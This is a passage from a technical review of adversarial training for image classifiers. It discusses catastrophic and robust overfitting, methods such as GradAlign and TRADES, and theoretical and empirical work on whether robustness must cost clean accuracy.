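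During FGSM training at 8/255, alignment was 0.95 until around pass 23, then fell to 0.05 within one pass. At the same time, accuracy against PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. FGSM had been a good attack before the failure, since the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM.

The same failure occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters, so it does not require depth. After the failure, one filter resembled a standard edge detector, which amplifies small pixel-level noise. Its weights had grown much larger than the other filters' weights, and setting it to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the failure in deep networks.

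Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

With this penalty, FGSM training avoided catastrophic overfitting at every budget tested, up to 32/255. The penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM and removes much of FGSM's speed advantage.

Two-step PGD also suffered catastrophic overfitting, though at larger perturbation budgets than FGSM, and GradAlign prevented it there too. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, report that without special care, training with fewer than seven steps often causes gradient masking, while using more than ten gave no significant benefit. A training attack may therefore need only about seven to ten steps to be strong enough at ordinary budgets.

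### Cheaper cures

*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) simplifies GradAlign by dropping the alignment penalty and keeping only the noise. Its method adds random noise to the image, then runs FGSM from the noisy image. The paper attributes the benefit to improved local linearity, after checking that ordinary data augmentation does not explain it. According to *SORA*, other work from 2022 used larger noise and stopped clipping the result to the budget.

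Another approach looks for early signs of failure in the attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes "abnormal" adversarial examples, whose loss is lower after the attack than before it. A few of them appear before catastrophic overfitting begins, when the loss surface is only slightly distorted. As a remedy, the paper proposes a penalty that discourages them.

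*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) compares 21 published training methods with a new one, using a benchmark that Pan co-wrote. The table shows some of the results under AutoAttack at 8/255, in percentages. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are harder sets of photographs with more classes. NuAT penalises differences between the network's scores on clean and altered images. The PGD row uses a running average of the network's weights. For every method, the benchmark keeps the weights that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images, so a run that failed late can still score well above zero.

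| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 |
| Pan's method | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 |
| FGSM with larger, unclipped noise | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 |
| The same with a penalty on abnormal examples | 47.38 | 22.74 | 8.74 |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 |
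| FGSM without a random start | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 |

The best one-step methods match PGD on CIFAR-10, so training against a weak attack does not necessarily produce a weak defence. But a method that works on one data set may fail on another. NuAT was within half a point of PGD on CIFAR-10 but reached about half of PGD's accuracy on the other two data sets. Results with the penalty on abnormal examples varied so much between runs on Tiny-ImageNet (a standard deviation of 11.65 points) that at least one run must have gone badly.

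### Drift in the weights

The breakdown of local linearity describes the failure but doesn't explain why training leads to it. To look for the cause, Pan saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches, along with their running average. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44–46% throughout.

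Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and measured the loss on FGSM examples along the way. After the failure, robust accuracy dropped by 69–77% along this line, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does not correct the drift.

The loss may be more sensitive to the failure than this suggests. Pan trained with strong label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to a much smaller value. With the smoothing Pan used, even a perfect ten-class model has a loss above 1.4, and a model that always gives each class equal probability has a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, 7.5% of it is a sizeable part of the range between these values. The accuracy of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's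 network against FGSM also doubled when the network failed, which suggests that the change can improve the training objective.

As a remedy, Pan checks accuracy against ten-step PGD after every pass and replaces the weights with their running average if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value. A one-step method that penalises differences between clean and altered scores failed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without this rule and in none of four with it. But the rule took effect in only one of the four runs that used it, so there is little direct evidence that it rescues a failing network. The rule does not save plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too. Pan acknowledges that this drift has a persistent direction, which random wandering would not produce.

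The measurements also show that a weak test can miss catastrophic overfitting. As accuracy against ten-step PGD collapsed, accuracy against three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, so robustness would have seemed to improve if only the weaker attack had been used.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats catastrophic overfitting as another case of overfitting to a backdoor trigger, a view closer to label leaking. In a backdoor attack, the trigger is a pattern planted in the training images so that the model later responds to it instead of the object. Recognising the trigger lowers the training loss, which would explain why training moves towards failure.

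### Robust overfitting

A strong training attack prevents these failures, but it does not prevent robust overfitting, a decline in robust accuracy late in training that reached almost seven points in Robey and colleagues' standard run. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to it in 2020. Stopping training at the peak recovers most of the loss. Gowal and colleagues report that Rice's group found PGD training with early stopping could match much of the gain claimed for newer methods such as TRADES, but TRADES stayed about one point ahead in Gowal and colleagues' own tests.

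Averaging the weights also helps. Gowal and colleagues gained 1.41 points of robust accuracy from it on CIFAR-10, and the averaged network stayed near its best for about 25 passes, so it matters less exactly when training stops.

Robust and catastrophic overfitting seem to need separate fixes. GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting for 200 passes through the training data, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion still saw slightly lower robustness on test images when they trained for more than 30. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes a common cause, in which the network forgets features that several classes share, gradually in robust overfitting and almost completely in catastrophic overfitting. However, this forgetting could also be a shared symptom of different causes.

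### Friendly training under AutoAttack

Addepalli and colleagues independently tested friendly training with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack, GAMA and the gradient-free Square Attack. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 | Square Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 | 26.47 |
| Friendly, 8/255 | 84.36 | 48.14 | 15.18 | 25.07 |
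| PGD, 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 | 32.25 |
| Friendly, 16/255 | 75.27 | 47.34 | 22.93 | 29.47 |

The original claim holds up well at 8/255. Friendly training gained 3.2 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.4 points against AutoAttack, a loss small enough to be chance. Its robustness is evidently real, because AutoAttack would probably have succeeded against a network that had only learned to resist a shortened PGD.

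When trained at 16/255, friendly training was ten points more accurate than PGD training on clean images and one point better at 8/255, but almost four points worse against GAMA at 16/255. The weaker protection at the full budget is to be expected, because friendly training's attack stops soon after the first error and the network therefore trains on fewer examples near the edge of the budget. On these figures, PGD training is the better choice for someone who expects attacks of 16/255 and can accept a clean accuracy of 65%.

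A related method, which stops PGD once the network scores a wrong class above the correct one by a set margin and raises that margin during training, also stayed robust under AutoAttack. At 8/255, Addepalli and colleagues measured 49.12% accuracy under this attack, compared with 48.68% for a PGD baseline tuned to a clean accuracy of about 80%. Clean accuracy was 80.95% for the method and 79.38% for the baseline.

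### Attacks that maximise the margin

Gowal and colleagues got a less favourable result when they changed what the adversary maximises. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255. In one version, PGD maximised cross-entropy. In another, it maximised the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the correct class, the quantity Robey and colleagues recommend. The outer step minimised cross-entropy in both.

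Under a 40-step PGD attack on the margin, the margin-trained network was slightly more accurate than the other network, at 54.72% against 53.87%. Under a stronger combination of attacks, which included the two self-tuning attacks from AutoAttack and a separate search for each wrong class, it was two points less accurate, at 48.79% against 50.80%. With 500,000 extra training images, the margin-trained network's accuracy fell from 61.53% on the first test to 55.18% on the second, while the other network's fell from 61.46% to 58.41%. Gowal and colleagues attribute the larger drop to gradient masking.

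This does not refute Robey and colleagues' method, because their adversary runs a separate search for every wrong class during training, while Gowal's ran only one search per image. But it means that aiming at errors is not enough if the search is too limited to find them. It also makes a full AutoAttack test of BETA-trained networks more important, because Robey and colleagues' main comparison relied on APGD.

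Even cross-entropy training can look more robust than it is. One very large network trained with MART, a variant that gives extra weight to misclassified examples, had 71.08% accuracy against 20-step PGD but 60.63% under Gowal and colleagues' stronger tests.

### Smaller training budgets

The boldest claim for a weaker adversary is that training at 4/255 can make a network more robust at 8/255 than training at 8/255 does. Wang and Zhang trained networks at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 (out of 255) and tested them all at 8. The budget of 4 gave the best result. After a long training run, that network had 92.9% clean accuracy, 60.3% accuracy against 200 steps of PGD on a margin loss, and 59.3% against 1,000 steps. The network trained at 8 had 53.6% against the 200-step attack.

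However, more steps do not make up for uninformative gradients. Wang and Zhang deliberately seek small gradients, reasoning that gradient attacks will then fail however many steps they take. This is hard to distinguish from gradient masking. Their method also moves some probability in the training labels from the correct class to the others. At a budget of 8, this change alone raised accuracy against 20-step PGD from 43.4% to 55.3%, so the result at a budget of 4 does not isolate the effect of the budget.

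Wang and Zhang tested images altered to fool other networks. These lowered accuracy less than direct attacks did, which they took as evidence against masking. But they report this test for networks trained at 8. The test can also detect only severe masking, because images made for one network are usually less effective against another.

In Gowal and colleagues' more controlled comparison, a slightly larger training budget helped slightly instead. They used PGD training with unchanged labels and tested at 8/255 with their strong combination of attacks. Accuracy under attack was 50.80% after training at 8/255, 51.65% at 8.8/255 and 51.81% at 9.6/255. They did not try budgets below 8/255, but Wang and Zhang's PGD results are too weak a basis for recommending half the budget.

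On this evidence, the safest way to weaken the adversary is to keep the full budget and stop the search soon after it finds an error. One-step attacks can also work if the loss stays nearly linear within the budget and the run is checked against a stronger attack. Single-search margin attacks look better under weak tests than strong ones, and the advantage of halving the budget has been shown only with PGD.

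## Must robustness cost accuracy on clean inputs?

Weakening the adversary reduces the loss of clean accuracy but doesn't remove it. Friendly adversarial training, for example, left a wide CIFAR-10 network about six percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary training did. Researchers disagree about whether any method could close the gap. Some argue that on certain data the most accurate classifier is not the most robust one, so no training method can produce a classifier that is both. Others argue that a classifier with both properties exists for ordinary images, and that the loss comes from too little data, too simple a model or a poor training method.

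### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that robustness must cost accuracy for one kind of data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals ηy, where η is small, plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

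With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise. The average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features is therefore more accurate than one that uses only x₁.

An adversary with a budget of 0.06 can reverse this by moving every weak feature 0.06 against the label. The average becomes −0.03y, and the averaging classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same budget can't change the sign of x₁, which is always 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

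The attack limits every other classifier too. At a budget of 2η, the altered weak features have exactly the distribution that they would have under the opposite label. Let A be a classifier's clean error rate on examples where x₁ matches the label, and B its clean error rate where x₁ doesn't match. Its overall clean error is

pA + (1 − p)B

Now suppose that the adversary attacks an example where x₁ matches the label. The result looks just like an unaltered example of the other class with a misleading x₁. The classifier gets the attacked example right only if it would get that unaltered one wrong, which happens at rate B. By the same reasoning, it gets attacked examples with a misleading x₁ right at rate A. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most

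pB + (1 − p)A

If the clean error is at most δ, this expression is largest when all the errors fall where x₁ is misleading, so that A = 0 and B = δ/(1 − p). That gives Tsipras and colleagues' bound:

robust accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the right-hand side is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%. The classifier that uses only x₁ reaches this last limit. The bound is also nearly tight at higher clean accuracies. For example, a classifier that follows x₁ on a random fifth of inputs and the weak features on the rest has almost exactly 99% clean and 19% robust accuracy.

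The bound holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly, so more data or a larger model would not help. Adversarial training does not cause the tradeoff either. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a standard linear classifier on this distribution, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% on both.

Photographs may not resemble this distribution. As a partial check, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens in MNIST. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training put no weight on pixels below a correlation threshold set by the budget. When they ran ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, the resulting classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding weaker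 pixels then raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as the model predicts.

In the deep networks tested, larger adversarial budgets reduced clean accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 92.20% with ordinary training to 89.64% at a budget of 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. At 8/255, replacing half of each batch with unaltered images raised clean accuracy by about five points but lowered robust accuracy by about four. On MNIST, adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 did not reduce clean accuracy.

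### Predictive features that are not robust

The weak features in this model are invented, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that standard image data sets contain many similar features. They define a feature as a function from inputs to numbers. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if that correlation survives the worst allowed alteration of the input. A non-robust feature is useful, but an attack can remove or reverse its correlation. In the example above, the attack changes each weak feature's correlation with the label from 0.03 to −0.03.

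To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network would assign them to a chosen wrong class, then labelled them with that class. An altered picture might still look like a dog to people but have the label "cat". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) recounts that new networks trained on such data classified ordinary test images well. If the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the new networks should have learned nothing about real cats, so the alterations must have contained patterns that real cats also have.

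In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set with the non-robust features removed as far as they could. Networks trained on it in the ordinary way were much less vulnerable to attack, but *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that they also classified natural images less accurately. We would expect this if ordinary networks get some of their accuracy from features that an adversary can flip.

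The experiment doesn't show that a network needs those features to reach this accuracy. Removing non-robust features from an image may also remove robust information, and a better learner might get more out of what remains. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* also asks whether the non-robust features are real aspects of the world. If some are artefacts of how people collected the images, a robust network would lose accuracy on the benchmark without becoming worse at recognising cats.

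### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, accepted that there is a trade-off and designed a method to control it. They split the robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model misclassifies. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed alteration to change the answer. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5%, which add up to its robust error of 54.2%.

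Natural error and boundary error can conflict. Let x be a random number between 0 and 1, divide this range into intervals of length ε, and let the correct class alternate from one interval to the next. A classifier that knows the intervals has no natural error, but its boundary error is 100% because an adversary who can move x by ε can always reach a neighbouring interval. A constant classifier, which always gives the same answer, has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error. No classifier is more robust here, so collapsing to a constant answer would be the correct outcome of adversarial training.

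Standard adversarial training penalises a wrong answer on the altered input. TRADES instead minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ within the budget of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the model's output, and the second L measures how much the outputs on the clean and altered inputs differ. Only the first term uses the correct label. (Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for the weight that later papers call β.) One training step works like this:

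1. Add a tiny amount of random noise to the image. Without it, the two outputs would be identical and the gradient zero.
2. Run PGD within the budget to make the output on the altered image differ as much as possible from the output on the clean one.
3. Update the weights to lower the clean loss plus β times that difference.

At β = 0 this is ordinary training. Increasing β gives more weight to consistency relative to correctness. In the alternating example, the solution approaches the perfectly accurate classifier as β goes to zero and the constant one as β goes to infinity. The table shows how β affected an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Robust accuracy is measured against a 20-step PGD attack, and both accuracies are percentages.

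| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

As β rose, each additional point of robust accuracy came with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 5. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

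Zhang and colleagues take these figures to confirm their theory. The figures do show a trade-off for this method, but it may be smaller for other methods. In the same paper, a wide network trained using TRADES with β = 1 reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network had 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy under a similar attack, so TRADES did better on both. At least part of the loss in clean accuracy measured in 2017 was therefore avoidable.

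### How far apart the classes are

The alternating example works only because inputs of different classes lie within reach of each other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this is true of real images. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel value. If two images are more than 2ε apart, an adversary with budget ε can't turn them into the same image. The table shows the smallest distances found between images of different classes. Restricted ImageNet is a set of larger photographs grouped into a few broad classes.

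| Data set | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image | Twice the usual budget (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.200 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |

All of these distances exceed 2ε. Yang and colleagues left out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair would conflict only at a budget of about 27/255.

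They then prove that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust when the classes are separated. Suppose that any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, and that the classifier gives each input the class of the nearest possible input. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After an alteration smaller than r, it is less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the answer doesn't change. With the CIFAR-10 figures, an altered image would be at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from the rest.

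The proof requires knowing every possible image of each class. With only a training set, the rule becomes ordinary nearest-neighbour classification, which can fail. A test image's measured distance from every training image of a different class is at least 0.220, but its nearest training image of the same class may be even further away. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on a sample don't prove that the whole distribution is separated, but argue that conflicting images must at least be rare, since the test sets contain almost none.

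They conclude from this that the trade-off is not intrinsic. They point out that Tsipras and colleagues' distribution is not separated, because normally distributed noise is unbounded and x₁ sometimes disagrees with the label.

However, a sample from that distribution would pass the same test. Each of the 10,000 weak features has its own noise, so in a sample of 50,000, every pair of examples would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. An adversary with a budget of 0.06 can close a gap of only 0.12. Relative to the budget, such a sample looks about ten times better separated than CIFAR-10, yet the trade-off on new examples is provable. The measurements therefore rule out conflicts like those in the alternating example as a common problem, but not the presence of many weak features that an adversary can flip.

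Yang and colleagues' training experiments may be better evidence for their side. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones. On test images, these figures fell to 83.51% and 43.51%. An ordinary network's clean accuracy fell by only six points from training to test images. So the adversarially trained network was both accurate and robust on the images it was trained on, but generalised poorly to new ones.

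Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to improve generalisation, narrowed the gap. With TRADES at β = 3 on SVHN, it raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. With dropout, ordinary training reached 96.66% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and the best clean accuracy was still about seven points below that of ordinary training. Robust accuracy was measured against ten-step PGD, so those figures are probably somewhat too high.

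### Robust learning needs more data

If the difficulty is generalisation, more data should help. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared how many examples ordinary and robust learning need in a simple setting. Each input is a vector of d numbers, formed by adding independent zero-mean noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of a fixed vector, which is θ* for one class and −θ* for the other. θ* has length √d, so its typical entry has size 1, and σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

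In this model, a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. For instance, when d = 10,000, the entries of θ* are 1 or −1, and σ = 5, we can multiply one training example by its label and use the result as the weights w. On a new example, the score in favour of the correct class averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right.

An adversary with budget ε lowers this score by ε‖w‖₁. Most of w is noise, which brings ‖w‖₁ to about 41,000. With a budget of 0.3, the attack lowers the score by about 12,000 and succeeds on most inputs. Averaging 25 training examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1 and lowers ‖w‖₁ to about 12,000. The same attack then lowers the score by only 3,500, and nearly every answer stays correct.

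In general, the noise in each weight has to shrink from around d^(1/4) to around 1. Averaging n examples divides this noise by √n, so n must be on the order of √d. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give the same result as n = Ω(√d), which means n must grow at least in proportion to √d.

Schmidt and colleagues' result explains why robust accuracy is hard to achieve with limited data. It doesn't by itself explain why clean accuracy falls, since even one training example gives good clean accuracy in their model. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited data the classifier in this model is both accurate and robust, so the trade-off they describe doesn't occur there.

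### A cost that comes from finite data

Limited data can also lower clean accuracy directly, even when a perfect robust solution exists. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan et al., 2020) studies this effect in linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true output is a weighted sum of three features with weights (1, 0, 1). The only training input is (0, 0, 1), whose output is 1, and the smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1). If the adversary changes this input to (1, 1, 0), the true output is still 1, but the smallest weights that fit both the original and changed inputs are (0.5, 0.5, 1).

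The altered input has the right label, and the true weights fit it perfectly, but robust training can still make predictions on clean inputs worse. Suppose the first two features average zero on ordinary test inputs, with variances of 1 and 10. Ordinary training gets only the first weight wrong, by 1, so its average squared error is 1. Robust training gets the first two weights wrong by 0.5 each, so its error is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. Robust training does worse here because it gets the weight wrong on a feature that varies a lot. With enough training inputs, both methods would find the true weights and be equally accurate on clean inputs.

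*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) studied a curve-fitting problem where the robust solution is shaped like a staircase. The gap in clean error between robust and ordinary training shrank as the number of training points grew.

Both papers recommend robust self-training, which works in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large number of unlabelled inputs.
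3. Train the robust model on the labelled and newly labelled inputs together.

The new labels keep the robust model's predictions on ordinary inputs close to those of the ordinary model. In the example above, they would penalize weight on the second feature, because it varies so much on ordinary inputs. The weights whose predictions stay closest to the ordinary model's while still fitting the altered input are about (0.91, 0.09, 1). They give a clean error of 0.09, lower than with either of the other methods.

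Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in linear regression, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than ordinary training and achieves the lowest possible robust error. On CIFAR-10 with extra unlabelled images, the method improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every labelled-set size they tried. This is a weaker result than matching the clean accuracy of ordinary training, so the theorem may not carry over fully to deep networks. The unlabelled images also seem to matter, since a version of the method that Yang and colleagues ran without them had a clean accuracy of 84–85% on CIFAR-10, little better than adversarial training.

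Tsipras and colleagues observed what seems to be the opposite trend. When they trained on very few images, especially from MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy. As they added images, the benefit disappeared, and adversarial training then lowered clean accuracy. Both findings can be true. With very little data, adversarial training may help by discouraging the model from relying on chance patterns. As data grow, ordinary training may improve faster until robust training begins to catch up. The full data sets that Tsipras and colleagues used may be too small to show this last stage.

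### A 2026 method for improving both accuracies

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, also attribute the cost to how networks are trained. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with attacks of 8/255, but used 0.8/255 or no attack on images that a network classifies correctly until an attack of only 0.8/255 changes its answer. The networks' final robustness barely changed, and a suitable reduction in attack strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other images badly damaged robustness.

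Wang and colleagues conclude that full-strength attacks on fragile images complicate the decision boundary for no benefit. Max-margin training likewise gives images near the boundary a smaller budget. A simple explanation is that an image within 0.8/255 of the boundary is far from robust at 8/255. If training rarely makes the network robust on such an image anyway, giving up on it loses almost no robustness.

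Wang and colleagues' method attacks fragile images at a fixed, reduced strength. It also makes two randomly modified copies of an image (cropped or flipped, for example), attacks each copy, and blends the results. It then penalises the network if its output on the blend differs from the same blend of its outputs on the two copies before the attack. They also prove that, in Schmidt and colleagues' model, a related use of about √d unlabelled examples closes the gap between clean and robust generalisation.

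They report improvements in both clean and robust accuracy over four standard methods and 14 others on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. As with TRADES, this is evidence that earlier methods lost more accuracy than necessary. But these comparisons are with other robust networks, and showing that the loss can be eliminated would require matching the clean accuracy of ordinary training.

### Models that are too simple

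A robust and accurate classifier may also exist but be too complex for the chosen model. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gives a classification problem on which every linear classifier satisfies

robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive number γ. If γ were 0.5, a linear classifier with a clean error of 1% would have a robust error of at least 90%. To reduce the robust error to 50%, it would have to accept a clean error of at least 25%. Nakkiran attributes the cost to the simplicity of the classifier, because a more complex one can be both accurate and robust.

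A small change to Tsipras and colleagues' model shows how this can happen. Suppose each of the 10,000 weak features is exactly 1 or −1 and matches the label 51.5% of the time. The average of the features is again 0.03y with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a linear classifier that relies on them still fails at a budget of 0.06. But a classifier that first rounds every feature to 1 or −1 undoes any alteration smaller than 1. Its majority vote is then right 99.9% of the time, with or without the attack, so only linear classifiers now face the trade-off. Rounding does not help when the noise is normally distributed, because the weak features then have no fixed values to round to.

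Network size made a similar difference in Yang and colleagues' MNIST experiments. At a budget of 0.1, TRADES with β = 6 lowered the clean accuracy of a small convolutional network from 99.20% to 97.54%. In a larger network, clean accuracy was 99.51% with ordinary training and 99.59% with TRADES.

### How far the boundary moves

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, remove the limit on complexity and allow any two-class classifier. The most accurate one, the Bayes classifier, assigns each input to the class that is more probable for that input. They ask how far the boundary of the most robust classifier can lie from the Bayes boundary.

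They measure this with the Hausdorff distance, the furthest any point in one classifier's region can be from the other's. Their main theorem assumes that the Bayes boundary has no infinitely sharp spikes and that one class becomes clearly more probable with distance from the boundary. Under these conditions, the Hausdorff distance is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the boundary is also smooth.

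A one-dimensional example shows where the shift comes from. Suppose that near x = 0 the density of the first class is 0.5 − 3x and that of the second is 0.5 + x. The Bayes boundary is at 0, where the two are equal. An adversary with budget ε can cause an error on any input within ε of the boundary. The best robust boundary t therefore balances the first class's density at t − ε against the second's at t + ε:

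0.5 − 3(t − ε) = 0.5 + (t + ε)

This gives t = ε/2. With ε = 0.1, the boundary moves by 0.05. The extra clean error is the area between the two densities from 0 to 0.05, which is 0.005, or half a percentage point. Halving ε would halve the shift and cut the extra error to a quarter. If the two slopes were equal in size, the boundary would not move.

For a fixed distribution, robustness to a small enough budget ε reduces accuracy very little. Whether 8/255 is small enough for photographs depends on the constants. Morris and colleagues note that, for smooth boundaries, the constant typically grows in proportion to the number of dimensions d, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The bound could easily be larger than the whole range of pixel values, which would make it uninformative. Their version for finite data is even further from practice, because it needs at least about (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples.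 For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that number has more than 6,900 digits.

Morris and colleagues describe Tsipras and colleagues' result as one about linear classifiers, but the bound derived above holds for any classifier. The two theorems are still compatible, because Morris and colleagues fix the distribution and let the budget shrink, while Tsipras and colleagues fix the budget at twice the strength of the weak features, where the attack is most damaging. The Tsipras model also falls outside Morris and colleagues' assumptions, because its reliable feature takes only two values and so has no density.

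### A cost that remains with unlimited data

Another result supports the view that the cost is inherent. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies linear transformers, a simplified form of the network behind language models. The model receives a list of labelled examples and a new input, and predicts the new input's label without changing its weights. The adversary may alter the new input but not the examples.

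Each task has two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes the noise. The adversary may move an input by a total Euclidean length of up to e. For unaltered inputs, the best classifier weighs the features by

Σ⁻¹μ

Under attack, the best weights are

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

where I is the identity matrix and τ is the number for which τ times the length of these weights equals e. The effect is the same as adding extra noise of variance τ to every feature. Features with little noise lose most of their advantage.

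Suppose two features have means 1 and 0.3 and noise variances 1 and 0.01. The clean weights are (1, 30), so the classifier relies mainly on the second feature, which is small but very consistent. This classifier is 99.9% accurate on clean inputs, but an adversary with e of about 0.33 reduces its accuracy to 51%. For that budget τ is 0.2, which makes the robust weights about (0.83, 1.43). These weights raise accuracy against the same adversary to 80%, but lower clean accuracy to 93%.

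Kumano proves that a suitable linear transformer can approach the lowest robust error of any classifier as the number of examples in the prompt grows. This holds when μ is not zero, every direction has some noise, e is shorter than μ, and the transformer has enough layers. Adversarial pretraining leads the transformer towards this optimum, which has lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data. Robust prediction also needs more examples in the prompt than ordinary prediction.

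Robustness requires no loss of clean accuracy when both sets of weights point in the same direction. This happens when all features are equally noisy, so that Σ is a multiple of I, and more generally whenever μ involves only directions with the same amount of noise. Schmidt and colleagues' model has no lasting loss of accuracy because every feature has the same noise. Accuracy is lost when some of the evidence is faint but consistent, because such evidence is very useful on clean inputs and easy for an adversary to overturn.

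### The premises in dispute

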